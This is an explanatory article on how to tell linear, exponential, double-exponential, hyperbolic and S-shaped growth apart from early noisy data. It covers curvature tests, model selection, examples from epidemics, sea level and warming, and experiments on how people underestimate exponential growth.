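# Telling linear, exponential and double-exponential growth apart from early data

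## What linear, exponential and double-exponential growth are

A quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount in every period. One that grows exponentially gains the same percentage in every period, so it always takes the same time to double. In double-exponential growth, the percentage rises exponentially, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. Forecasters of technology, population and disease often fit one of these curves to a few early measurements and extend it, so the forecast depends heavily on which curve they picked.

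The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and reaches 2 after a year under each rule. The linear rule adds 1 every year. The exponential rule doubles the quantity every year. The double-exponential rule doubles it in the first year, and the number of doublings per year then grows by 20 per cent a year, to 1.2 in the second year and 1.44 in the third.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Double-exponential |
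|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 174 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | about 65 million |

At six months, the highest and lowest columns differ by 8 per cent, and the exponential and double-exponential columns differ by less than 2 per cent. After two years, those two are still only 15 per cent apart. By year ten, the exponential value is 93 times the linear value, and the double-exponential value is roughly 64,000 times the exponential value.

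The linear curve is A(t) = A₀ + kt and the exponential is A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value, t is time, k sets the pace and e is about 2.718. The exponential's doubling time is 0.69/k at every level, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A double exponential has an exponential in its exponent, as in A(t) = A₀^(e^(kt)). The last column of the table is 2^(5 × (1.2^t − 1)), which is the same kind of curve in different units.

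### Rate rules

A formula gives the level at each date. A rate rule, or differential equation, gives the speed of growth at each level, which makes it easier to see how the curves differ. *Exponential growth* (2020), an explainer from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) in Oxford, uses the example of red kites with plenty of food and no predators. Twenty birds raise twice as many chicks as ten, so the population grows at a speed proportional to its size. The rate rule is dA/dt = kA, where A is the size of the population and dA/dt is the rate at which it changes. Exponential growth can equivalently be defined as growth with a fixed doubling time.

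Economists often generalise this by raising A to a power r:

dA/dt = kA^r

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of whether AI systems that help to build their successors could set off runaway growth, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) considers growth whose speed is proportional to the current level raised to a power r. When r = 0, the current level does not affect the speed, and growth is linear. When r = 1, growth is exponential. Values of r between 0 and 1 give curves faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential; r = ½, for instance, gives growth with the square of time. When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date before which it passes every finite level.

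Suppose r = 2 and the quantity again starts at 1 and doubles in the first year. The solution is A(t) = 2/(2 − t). The second doubling takes six months, the third takes three, and infinitely many doublings fit in before the vertical asymptote at the end of year two. If r is closer to 1, the asymptote still exists but comes later. With r = 1.1 and the same first year, it comes after just under fifteen years.

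Researchers have applied this rule to the human population. The ecologist John Halley (2026), in *Hyper-exponential growth in an epidemic model*, writes it as a growth rate per head that rises with a power of the population, and calls world population before 1965 the paramount example of growth faster than exponential. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in 1960 fitted a curve to 24 population estimates spanning about 2,000 years, and the curve becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. It was more accurate than many demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, but the actual population began to fall below it in about 1993. As Ord points out, modellers generally expect growth to stop following the rule before the asymptote, and the hyperbola may still describe a long stretch of growth before that.

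In the power family, everything faster than exponential is hyperbolic, so it is tempting to conclude that all superexponential growth (growth that eventually overtakes every exponential) must head for a vertical asymptote. This is an accident of the family. Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = A log(A)

If L is log(A), the natural logarithm of A, then the growth rate of A is L. This growth rate is also the speed at which L changes, so dL/dt = L. This is the exponential rule applied to the logarithm, so L grows as e^t and A grows as A₀^(e^t), a double exponential.

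This curve has no vertical asymptote because A would take infinitely long to reach infinity. If A grows at a rate f(A), each small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time from A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. For f(A) = A², the integral is finite. For f(A) = A log(A), the integral up to A grows as log(log(A)), which rises very slowly but has no upper limit. A quantity that starts at e and follows this second rule reaches 10¹⁰⁰ after about 5.4 units of time, but it remains finite at every date.

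Raising the logarithm to any power even slightly above 1, as in A × log(A)^1.01, brings the asymptote back. Multiplying the original rule by log(log(A)) instead gives triple-exponential growth, which has no asymptote. Ord considers the zone between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote narrow when growth is continuous, but he argues from the causes of growth that it widens a great deal once each round of a feedback loop takes a minimum time. He also notes that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the A × log(A) rule for technological progress because it avoids growth to infinity in finite time.

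The formula behind the table looks odd because dA/dt = A log(A) holds only for a particular choice of unit. A quantity that starts at exactly 1 never changes under this equation, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The table's quantity starts at 1, but in units one thirty-second as large it starts at 32, and the last column then follows dA/dt = 0.18 × A log(A).

A growth rate can rise without the growth being double-exponential. If a measure grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after, its percentage growth rate is rising linearly. Ord gives the resulting curve as e^(0.05t²), which overtakes every exponential but is neither double-exponential nor hyperbolic. Halley explains that the same form arises in biology when natural selection steadily raises a population's growth rate, in proportion to the genetic variation in fitness, which adds a t² term to the exponent.

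All the curves so far rise forever. The logistic curve does not, and it is the standard case of a sigmoid, or S-curve. Its rule takes the exponential and subtracts a term that is tiny at first:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. When A is 1 per cent of K, the quantity grows at 99 per cent of the exponential pace, and when A is half of K, it grows at half that pace. This halfway point is the inflection point, where growth per period stops rising and begins to fall. If the exponential column of the table had a ceiling of 1,000 and the same k, the first five years would barely change, with the quantity reaching 31 instead of 32, but by year ten it would be 506 instead of 1,024.

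### The logarithmic scale

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, not equal amounts as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The natural logarithm of A₀e^(kt) is ln(A₀) + kt, a straight line with slope k. Exponential growth at any rate is therefore a straight line on this axis, and its slope gives the doubling time.

In Britain's first wave of covid-19, the cumulative count of confirmed cases rose from 11 on 23 February 2020 to 12,647 on 23 March. On an ordinary axis the counts curve upwards. CEBM found that their natural logarithms lie roughly along a straight line that rises by 0.251 a day, which gives a doubling time of 0.693/0.251, or 2.76 days. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, also used a logarithmic axis in 1965 for the chart behind Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles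 about every two years. According to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), he had only a handful of points, and they formed a nearly straight line.

| Curve | Ordinary axis | Logarithmic axis | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Straight | Rises, ever more gently | Lengthens |
| Exponential | Bends upwards | Straight | Constant |
| Double-exponential | Bends upwards, more sharply | Bends upwards, itself in the shape of an exponential | Shrinks towards zero, never gets there |
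| Hyperbolic | Climbs towards a vertical line | Climbs towards the same vertical line | Reaches zero at a finite date |
| Logistic | S-shaped | Nearly straight, then flattens | Nearly constant, then lengthens; no more doublings above half the ceiling |

The faster curves all bend upwards on an ordinary axis, so the second column is of little help in telling them apart. They can be told apart in the third column by their curvature, which is the bend left after the best straight line is removed. Upward curvature on a logarithmic axis means growth faster than exponential, and downward curvature means slower. Halley's chart of world population is roughly straight up to 1500 and then curves upwards until the late 1960s.

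Three evenly spaced readings are enough to calculate curvature, which is the growth in the second interval minus the growth in the first, both measured in doublings. For years 0, 1 and 2 of the opening table, the curvature is zero for the exponential column, 0.2 of a doubling for the double exponential and about −0.4 for the linear. The sign is correct in each case, but real readings, unlike these, contain errors.

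### Shape depends on the measure

Plotting a quantity on a logarithmic axis changes only how its growth is drawn, but recording its logarithm as the measurement changes the type of growth. If A grows exponentially, log(A) grows linearly and e^A grows double-exponentially, and all three can describe the same events.

Ord gives the example of computer chess, where progress has been roughly linear in Elo rating. Some writers contrast this with exponential progress elsewhere. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. On the usual scale, a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 50 points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by ten every eight years. Ord doubts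 that there is always a fact about which measure is the natural one. The question is easier to settle for counts of transistors or infected people than for scores of ability, and it is a serious problem for measures of AI.

The type of growth can depend on the measure. Growth can be superexponential in A but exponential, or slower, in log(A). A vertical asymptote in A also appears in log(A), because when a quantity passes every finite level, its logarithm does too. But the asymptote may disappear in a measure that has a maximum. Ord compares a machine's average time between failures with its reliability, the percentage of answers it gets right. Suppose the error rate starts at 10 per cent and falls by one percentage point a year. The machine then completes an average of 10 tasks per failure at the start, 20 after five years and 100 after nine, and the figure becomes infinite in year ten.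 Tasks per failure follow a hyperbola, while reliability rises in a straight line to 100 per cent.

The shape of a growth curve also depends on what is counted. If a constant 100 is added to the exponential column of the opening table, as with a counter that did not start from zero, the total grows by 1 per cent in the first year and by 84 per cent in the tenth. On a logarithmic axis the total bends upwards, even though the growing part has a constant doubling time. A sum of exponentials with different growth rates also bends upwards. In Halley's epidemic model, every variant of a virus spreads exponentially in the early stages, each new one at a higher constant rate than the one before. As the faster variants take over, the total number of infected people grows faster than any exponential, and with an unlimited supply of people to infect it would become infinite after about 144 days.

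### Two confusions in naming

In everyday speech "exponential" often just means "fast". Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, list this among the misconceptions that keep people from recognising exponential growth. Two others are the beliefs that all growth is either linear or exponential and that growing without limit defines an exponential, though linear growth has no limit either. A sum that earns 1 per cent a year grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. Equating "exponential" with "fast" does the most harm early on. At the end of February 2020 Britain had 47 confirmed cases of covid-19, and the daily additions would not have looked fast to a politician in a country of millions, but within a month the count had passed 12,000.

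"Double exponential" has a worse problem, because some writers use it for a curve that levels off. The Gompertz curve is a sigmoid whose growth rate decays exponentially. Its rule and solution, as *Understanding patient-derived tumor organoid growth through an integrated imaging and mathematical modeling* sets them out for tumour tissue grown in the laboratory, are

dN/dt = a × e^(−bt) × N, so that N(t) = N₀ × exp((a/b)(1 − e^(−bt)))

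where exp(x) means e^x. One exponential does stand inside another here, and that is the reason for the name. In *Comparison of Growth Patterns of COVID-19 Cases*, which uses the model for Austria, Switzerland and Israel, the various Gompertz curves are ones "which have in common being double exponential". The inner exponent is negative, however, so the growth rate dies away and N approaches a ceiling of N₀ × e^(a/b). Make b negative and the same formula becomes a true double exponential.

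In the terms of the opening table, the Gompertz counterpart also doubles once in the first year, but each later year brings a sixth fewer doublings than the year before instead of a fifth more. The total number of doublings approaches six, so the quantity never exceeds 64.

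## How much data it takes to see a curve bend

The double exponential in the opening table gains an extra fifth of a doubling in its second year, which is easy to see in exact figures but not in readings that are each off by a third. How long a forecaster must wait to see a bend depends on the size of the errors, the length of the record and the curves being compared. A straight line and an exponential separate within a few doublings, while an exponential and a double exponential can take a dozen. The ceiling of an S-curve may not show in early data at all.

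### A straight line against an exponential

An exponential that starts at 1 and grows at rate g can be written as a series:

e^(gt) = 1 + gt + (gt)²/2 + (gt)³/6 + …

The first two terms form a straight line with the same starting value and opening slope as the exponential, so the gap between the two curves begins with (gt)²/2. This term is tiny when gt is small, and it quadruples when the time doubles. After a tenth of the doubling time, gt is 0.07 and the gap is 0.25 per cent of the starting value. After a full doubling time, gt is 0.69 and the gap is 31 per cent.

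In practice, a forecaster fits a line to all the data instead of extending the opening slope, which makes the curve much harder to see. Over one doubling, the exponential lies about 5 or 6 per cent of the starting value above the least-squares line (the one with the smallest sum of squared misses) at the two ends, and 3 per cent below it in the middle. The largest miss grows to 38 per cent of the starting value over two doublings and 136 per cent over three. Unless the readings are very poor, three or four doublings are enough to tell an exponential from a line.

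### An exponential against a double exponential

Over a limited span, the upward bend of a double exponential on a logarithmic axis is close to a parabola, so the usual test fits

ln(A) = a + bt + ct²

and asks whether c differs from zero. For an exponential, c is zero. If growth is speeding up, c is positive, and 2c is the amount by which the growth rate rises per unit of time. A hyperbola gives a positive c too. To tell it from a double exponential, one has to measure how the bend itself changes, which takes better data still.

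Suppose n evenly spaced readings cover a span T, and each has an independent random error with standard deviation σ in natural-log units. The standard error of c, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is then about

13.4σ / (√n × T²)

Particle physicists use the same algebra to work out a charged particle's momentum from the curvature of its track in a magnetic field, measured at a few layers of detector. *An extension of the Gluckstern formulas for multiple scattering* (Drasal and Riegler, 2018) gives the exact result for any number of evenly spaced layers. The approximation above is good when there are many readings, but with ten it gives 4.2σ/T², while the exact figure is 3.5σ/T².

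The error is proportional to the noise σ, and averaging over n readings reduces it by a factor of √n. T is squared because the term ct² grows with the square of time. The constant 13.4 is the square root of 180, and T²/13.4 is the standard deviation of t² around its best-fit straight line over the span. The formula therefore compares the noise with the part of the parabola that a straight line cannot fit. With n fixed, doubling the span cuts the error to a quarter, while doubling the number of readings within the same span cuts it by a factor of only 1.4. Matching the gain from doubling the span would take sixteen times as many readings.

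Suppose a quantity's growth rate starts at one doubling a year and rises by 10 per cent a year, so that the quantity grows 85-fold in five years. Ten readings are evenly spaced over that time, with σ = 0.5, so about two thirds of them fall between 0.61 and 1.65 times the true value. The true curve is about 17 per cent above the best-fitting exponential at both ends of the record and 10 per cent below it in the middle. The scatter is much larger than either difference, and the bend is only 0.6 of its standard error.

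By convention, a bend counts as significant when its estimate is more than about two standard errors from zero. If the true bend is two standard errors, the estimate passes this test about half the time. In the example, the bend reaches two standard errors after 8.4 years, when the growth rate has more than doubled and the quantity has grown about 7,500-fold. After ten years, the bend is 3.1 standard errors. At five years, about 9 in 100 such records would pass the test, compared with 5 in 100 for a true exponential, although the two curves already imply quite different dates for later milestones.

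Reducing the noise from σ = 0.5 to σ = 0.1 shortens the wait for even odds to 4.2 years. With the original noise, reaching even odds at five years would take about 160 readings instead of ten.

The table applies the same formula to other records. For each one, it shows how much the growth rate must rise between the start and end of the record for ten independent readings to have a 50% chance of detecting the change.

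| Doublings in the record | Typical error 10 per cent (σ = 0.1) | Typical error a factor of 1.65 (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Growth rate must double | No steady rise is large enough |
| 10 | Must rise by 23 per cent | Must triple |
| 30 | Must rise by 7 per cent | Must rise by 41 per cent |

The table measures the length of a record in doublings, not years, because the number of doublings is what matters. A quantity that doubles every decade takes a century to reach the second row, while one that doubles every four months takes a little over three years. The shapes can be told apart when the readings are precise and the record covers many doublings.

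Astronomers have the same difficulty with a newly discovered asteroid because they may see only a short stretch of its path. *Orbit Determination with Topocentric Correction* (2007) points out that modern surveys observe shorter arcs than the classical methods assumed, so the curvature may not be statistically significant. Its threshold for significance is a chi-squared value of 9, which equals three standard errors for a single measure of bend.

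### Errors that carry over

The formula assumes that the error in one reading is independent of the error in the next, but errors in real records often persist. If a health service expands testing, its case counts stay higher from then on, and if people change their habits, the growth rate itself may shift permanently.

Something similar happens in particle detectors, where each layer knocks the particle slightly off course and so affects every later reading. Drasal and Riegler show that when this effect dominates, spreading the same total material over more layers hardly improves the measurement of curvature. With three layers the error is 15 per cent above the lowest error that any number of layers can reach, and with six it is 2 per cent above.

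The next table extends the comparison to a time series, where a longer span can also include more shocks. Each entry is the factor by which the standard error of c shrinks.

| Type of error | Twice the readings, same span | Twice the span, same number of readings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in each reading | 1.4 | 4 |
| Permanent shocks to the level | About 1 | 2.8 |
| Permanent shocks to the growth rate | About 1 | 1.4 |

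Someone who uses the first row for data that belong in the third will report a standard error that is much too small, and may mistake a chance run of favorable shocks for an underlying growth pattern.

Detecting a bend can take more than a century of data, as sea-level records show. To test whether the sea is rising faster than a straight line, researchers add a squared term to the fit and check whether it differs from zero. The mathematics is the same as for a bend on a logarithmic axis, although sea level is measured on an ordinary one. Haigh, Wahl and colleagues (2014), in *Timescales for detecting a significant acceleration in sea level rise*, applied this test to ten tide gauges, their average and a global reconstruction. Individual gauges rarely showed a significant acceleration, particularly in records shorter than about 130 years. New York's full record showed one, but its data from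 1880 or 1900 onward did not. Even in the global reconstruction, periods shorter than about 90 years could show either acceleration or deceleration, depending on the starting date.

The start of a record matters so much because the estimated curvature depends heavily on the readings at both ends. With ten independent readings, errors in the first and last account for 55 per cent of the variance of the estimated bend. A single early shock can therefore hide an acceleration. Satellites recorded a slower rise in sea level in their second decade than in their first, although scientists had expected a faster one. Fasullo, Nerem and Hamlington (2016), in *Is the detection of accelerated sea level rise imminent?*, traced this largely to the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the oceans. Their recovery through the mid to late 1990s made the early rise look unusually fast.

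Haigh and colleagues also extended their records to 2100 along several projected paths, with 10,000 random versions of the natural variability for each record. On paths to a rise of half a metre or a metre, single gauges would not consistently show an acceleration until as late as the 2030s. Comparing the rates of successive ten-year periods, a popular alternative, did worse. On the half-metre path, it would find no unprecedented rate before 2100 in any of the twelve records. Windows of 30 to 40 years did best. Explaining the variability and subtracting it helped most. Allowing for the water stored behind dams made the acceleration in the average of the ten gauges significant.

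There is a similar dispute over whether global warming has sped up. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, searched four temperature records from 1850 to 2023 for a recent change in the rate of warming and found little evidence of one. Their method could have detected only a large change, so this result is weak evidence that the rate has not changed. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Global warming is happening, but not statistically ‘surging,’ new study finds* (2024), warming would have had to speed up by at least 55 per cent in 2012 for the change to be detectable by 2024. A 35 per cent increase in 2010 would not be detectable until about 2035.

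In 2026 Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf reported that warming had accelerated significantly. In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, the climate scientist Nathan Lenssen (2026) explains that the raw temperatures still show no detectable acceleration, but that three different statistical methods detect it after Foster and Rahmstorf remove the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun. Lenssen considers the methods generally sound but notes that the tests don't account for error in the adjustment itself. Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, still urged caution in the Live Science article *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

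### An exponential against an S-curve

The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below the exponential it started from equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 5 per cent of the ceiling it is 5 per cent below the exponential, and at 20 per cent it is 20 per cent below. The gap is small for most of the early growth, and fitting an exponential to the data hides part of it because the fitted growth rate comes out slightly lower.

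In 2020 the engineer Constance Crozier used a simulation to find out how early an S-curve can be identified. She picked an S-curve at random, sampled points from it with random errors, and refitted an S-curve by least squares as more points arrived. In the exponential phase the fit was very bad. It was still wrong with more than 40 points, well into the nearly straight middle stretch, and matched the true curve only once the data began to level off. This was an easy test, since the data came from the type of S-curve she was fitting. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, cite her among the few people who had already pointed out the problem.

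The algebra shows what early data can and cannot fix. Well before its inflection point, at time t₀, a logistic curve with ceiling K and initial growth rate k is approximately

A(t) ≈ K × e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt)

Early readings determine k and the product K × e^(−kt₀), but not K and t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the product unchanged, and so the early curve. The same holds for a ceiling about a thousand times as high and an inflection point ten doubling times later.

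In *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation*, Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues (2020) fitted logistic curves to French covid-19 case counts from 4 to 20 March 2020, dropping days from one end of the record or the other. Every fit had an R² (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) above 0.99, and the confidence intervals were no wider than the plotted lines. But the predicted final total changed greatly depending on the last few days of data. They then replaced the last count with random values that varied by about 20 per cent and refitted a hundred times. The forecasts were too spread out to be informative for Britain, which was still early in its epidemic, but were closer together for Italy, which was further along.

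A model is structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine its parameters, and practically identifiable if the available data determine them with useful precision. The logistic curve is structurally identifiable, because three exact readings determine its three parameters. Practical identifiability is harder. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, measured it by simulating epidemics, fitting models to the first part of each and comparing the upper and lower limits of the confidence intervals. The intervals generally narrowed as the data covered a longer period, and tended to widen with more noise and when more parameters were estimated together. They also warn that a narrow interval may miss the true value more often than it should, and the French fits look like a case of this.

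All of this assumes that the S-curve is logistic. In *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, Stuart Armstrong, later a co-author of *Sigmoids behaving badly*, argued that this assumption conceals the greater difficulty. The general rule for a sigmoid is

dA/dt = k × H(A) × A

where H is the damping, a factor that starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. For the logistic curve H is 1 − A/K, a straight line. In an epidemic, that corresponds to people who all have equally many contacts and meet one another at random. Real people have different numbers of friends, their friends know each other, and they change their behaviour during a pandemic. H could have many other forms, and the forecaster has to estimate its form as well as its parameters from data in which it is still close to 1.

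Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which H stays at exactly 1 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, then falls in a straight line to zero. Growth below the halfway point is purely exponential, so even infinitely many exact readings from that stretch could not locate the ceiling. Passing the inflection point does not always help either, since they also draw curves that agree up to that point and then level off at different heights.

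When growth moves from one population to another, early data can fail to show what will happen later. In one simulated epidemic, a tenth of the people differ from the rest in immunity and incubation period. Two versions with different settings produce the same case counts for 18 days and then diverge sharply. New technologies may spread in a similar way. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and if the majority behave differently, early sales don't indicate how large the market will eventually be.

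Before the inflection point, fitted S-curves also tend to put the ceiling too low. In another simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues refitted a logistic curve as the cases came in. Until the true inflection point, at around day 20, the fitted inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so these fits predicted a ceiling of about twice the current level. They suggest treating the fitted ceiling as a lower bound until the inflection point, unless there is reason to think that the damping is strong at the start and weakens later.

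Forecasts of real quantities have failed in this way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters have repeatedly announced an imminent peak while production kept rising. Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020), in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, fitted a flexible S-curve and predicted a final total of 1,760,569 American cases. Sandberg and colleagues list the paper among early forecasts that proved too optimistic despite accounting for the known fitting problems.

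Theodore Modis, who estimates that he has fitted at least 15,000 logistic curves, is more optimistic about them. With Alain Debecker he ran one of the largest studies of their errors. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 simulated data sets. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each reading is accurate to within 10 per cent, they found, the estimated ceiling is within 20 per cent of the truth with 90 per cent confidence. (In a later essay Modis puts the confidence at 95 per cent.)

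The rule is hard to apply before the curve flattens, because a forecaster who does not know the ceiling cannot tell whether the data cover half of the curve. The simulated data were also logistic by construction, so the result does not address Armstrong's objection. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, accepts that fitting programs are biased towards low ceilings. He makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, but his forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18 per cent too low ten years later. He attributes this to bad luck, since the error was within the expected range. He also believes that logistic growth is a natural law of competition for limited resources, but this is a claim about causes, which early readings cannot settle.

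Knowing one of the parameters in advance may help less than one would hope. Sandberg and colleagues took five readings from the lower half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, which they take as a sign that knowing the growth rate helps. But their method started by assuming a ceiling anywhere between 0 and 2, so guessing the midpoint without using the readings would have given the correct answer. The estimates also varied more when the growth rate was known.

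### What selection criteria can decide

Statisticians have standard tools for choosing between models. The best known is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln(L)

Here p is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood, the probability that the best-fitting version of the model assigns to the data. The preferred model is the one with the lowest AIC, so an extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for adding it.

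When the AIC is used to choose between a straight line and a parabola on a logarithmic axis, the result depends only on the estimated bend and its standard error. If the size of the scatter is known, the AIC selects the parabola whenever the bend exceeds 1.4 standard errors. This happens by chance in about 16 per cent of true exponentials. In the worked example, it happens in about 23 per cent of records at five years, so selecting the parabola means little at that stage. With ten readings and a scatter that must also be estimated, the AIC selects the parabola for about a quarter of true exponentials. The small-sample correction, AICc, reduces this to about one in twenty, roughly the same standard as the two-standard-error test.

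The AIC estimates how well each model would predict new readings from the same stretch of time, not how well it extrapolates. If the damping has not yet begun, an exponential and an S-curve fit equally well, and the exponential scores better only because it has one parameter fewer. Its better score is therefore no evidence that the ceiling is far away. The AIC also compares only the models it is given, so one of them will score best even if all of them are wrong.

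Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 study by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, which simulated data from known processes and found that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification". Growth curves are especially hard to tell apart because, with suitable parameters, one can closely imitate another. *A New Method to Determine the Presence of Continuous Variation in Parameters* (2021) describes the choice among similar shapes as still a challenging problem, despite the many criteria available. A single flexible model can also produce almost identical curves from different sets of parameters. When *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth* (2014) tested growth models on tumours in 20 animals, the generalised logistic had this problem but the other models did not.

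Cross-validation is the other common tool. It leaves out part of the data, fits the model to the rest and checks the prediction for the missing part. If the missing readings come from the middle of the record, this tests interpolation, which all the candidate curves do well. Leaving out the last readings, as in a back-test, comes closer to the forecaster's problem, but it removes the most informative part of the record from the fit. Setting aside the last three of ten readings makes the standard error of the bend two and a half times as large. Passing such a test also shows only that a curve could predict as far as the end of the existing data. Faranda and colleagues used cross-validation to see how unstable the forecasts were, not to choose the model.

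### Raw values or logarithms

Whether a line or an exponential fits better can depend on whether the curves are fitted to raw values or to their logarithms. Least squares on raw values minimises absolute errors, while least squares on logarithms minimises percentage errors. Suppose five yearly readings are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. On raw values, the line fits better, with a sum of squared errors of 1.1 against 1.7 for the exponential. On logarithms, the exponential fits better, with 0.08 against 0.13. The results differ because the first three readings double exactly, the last two fall short of doubling, and logarithms give more weight to the small early readings.

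The imbalance becomes extreme in longer exponential records. If a quantity doubles from one reading to the next over ten readings, and every reading has the same percentage error, the last reading contributes about three quarters of the expected squared error on raw values, and the last two together contribute 94 per cent. A fit to the raw values is then close to a fit to the last few points.

The right scale depends on the type of error. Logarithms suit errors that are a constant percentage of the value, while raw values suit errors of constant size, such as an instrument's background noise, which would make the logarithms of small early readings erratic. Errors in counts fall between the two. In the simplest model, a count of 10 typically varies by about a third and a count of 10,000 by 1 per cent. Karami and colleagues build this pattern into one of their fitting methods. The type of error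 also matters for S-curves, because the damping has to be inferred from the ratio of growth to size. Sandberg and colleagues point out that errors of constant size are more likely than percentage errors to distort this ratio.

AIC values from the two scales are not directly comparable because the likelihoods refer to different units. Adding twice the sum of the logarithms of the readings to the AIC of the logarithmic fit makes them comparable. For the five readings above, the exponential with percentage errors then has an AIC 0.45 lower than the straight line with constant errors, a difference far too small to choose between them. For the sixth year, the line predicts 10.9 and the exponential predicts 18.9.

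## Experiments on how people extend a growth curve

People often forecast growth by eye from a few figures or a chart, without fitting a curve. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people do this since the 1970s. In most of their experiments, people underestimate exponential growth, a tendency known as exponential growth bias. Its cause is less clear. People may fail to recognise the curve, recognise it but get the arithmetic wrong, or expect the growth to slow down, which is often a good guess.

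### The 1975 study

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the experiment that started this research. They showed people numbers or graphs that followed the function y = e^(bx) and asked them to extend the series by intuition. With b = 1, for example, the series begins 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 and reaches about 22,000 at the tenth term. According to a law review article by Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 per cent of the participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

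Wagenaar and Sagaria modelled these answers by assuming that people use only a fraction, β, of the true exponent. According to a 1977 follow-up, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, β was about 0.20 for series of numbers and 0.04 for graphs. The series above grows by a factor of 148 between its fifth and tenth terms. Someone with a β of 0.20 would expect it to grow by a factor of 2.7, and someone with a β of 0.04 by a factor of 1.2.

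The study became a standard citation during the covid-19 pandemic, but some critics now reject it, arguing that the fault lay in its design rather than in the participants' reasoning. One good reason for caution is that the scoring treats the exponential as the only correct continuation. A fourth-degree polynomial also passes exactly through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and its tenth term is 4,353, a fifth of the exponential's. The exponential is a far simpler rule, but the numbers alone do not rule out the polynomial. However, the objection does not account for answers below a tenth of the exponential's value, which are also well below the polynomial's.

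The long extrapolation also magnifies small mistakes. In the example, each term is 2.72 times the one before. Someone who estimates this factor as 2.36, which is 13 per cent too low, will be below half of the correct answer five steps later. To fall below a tenth, they would have to estimate it as about 1.7. The finding that 90 per cent of people answered below half of the correct value is therefore weaker evidence of a serious misunderstanding than the finding that two thirds answered below a tenth.

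People answering by intuition can fail because they misunderstand the growth or because they can't do the sum in their heads. The 1977 follow-up suggests that difficulty mattered a great deal. Errors were considerably smaller when the series decreased instead of increased, for both numbers and graphs, and about a quarter of the people in the numerical conditions answered correctly. Individual differences, which had been small in earlier experiments, also became considerable. The researchers concluded that extending a rising series is too hard to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Because a test that almost everyone fails can't reveal differences in ability, this casts doubt on another 1975 result, that mathematical training made no difference.

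Later experiments with different designs found an error in the same direction, so these objections do not overturn that finding. The values of β are less well supported, and it would be a mistake to treat them as constants of human judgement.

### When people know the growth rate

Schonger and Sele told people how fast the curve grew instead of leaving them to guess. In late March 2020 they asked 227 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. They told one group the daily growth rate and the other group the doubling time, which were equivalent apart from rounding. The students then estimated, without a calculator, how many cases there would be after 30 days. They were also asked how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the disease from a faster growth rate to a slower one.

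| Question | True answer | Median, told the rate | Median, told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth: 9 per cent a day, or doubling every 8 days | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Fast growth: 26 per cent a day, or doubling every 3 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the disease | About 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

On the fast-growth question, 90 per cent of the students who knew the rate answered too low, compared with 67 per cent of those who knew the doubling time. Adding 26 per cent of the original 974 cases every day would give about 8,600 after 30 days, so the median answer among students who knew the rate, 15,000, is much closer to linear growth than to the correct answer. The other group's median of 256,000 equals 974 rounded to 1,000 and doubled eight times, when it should be doubled ten times. Some of these students may have understood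 the process well but miscounted the doublings.

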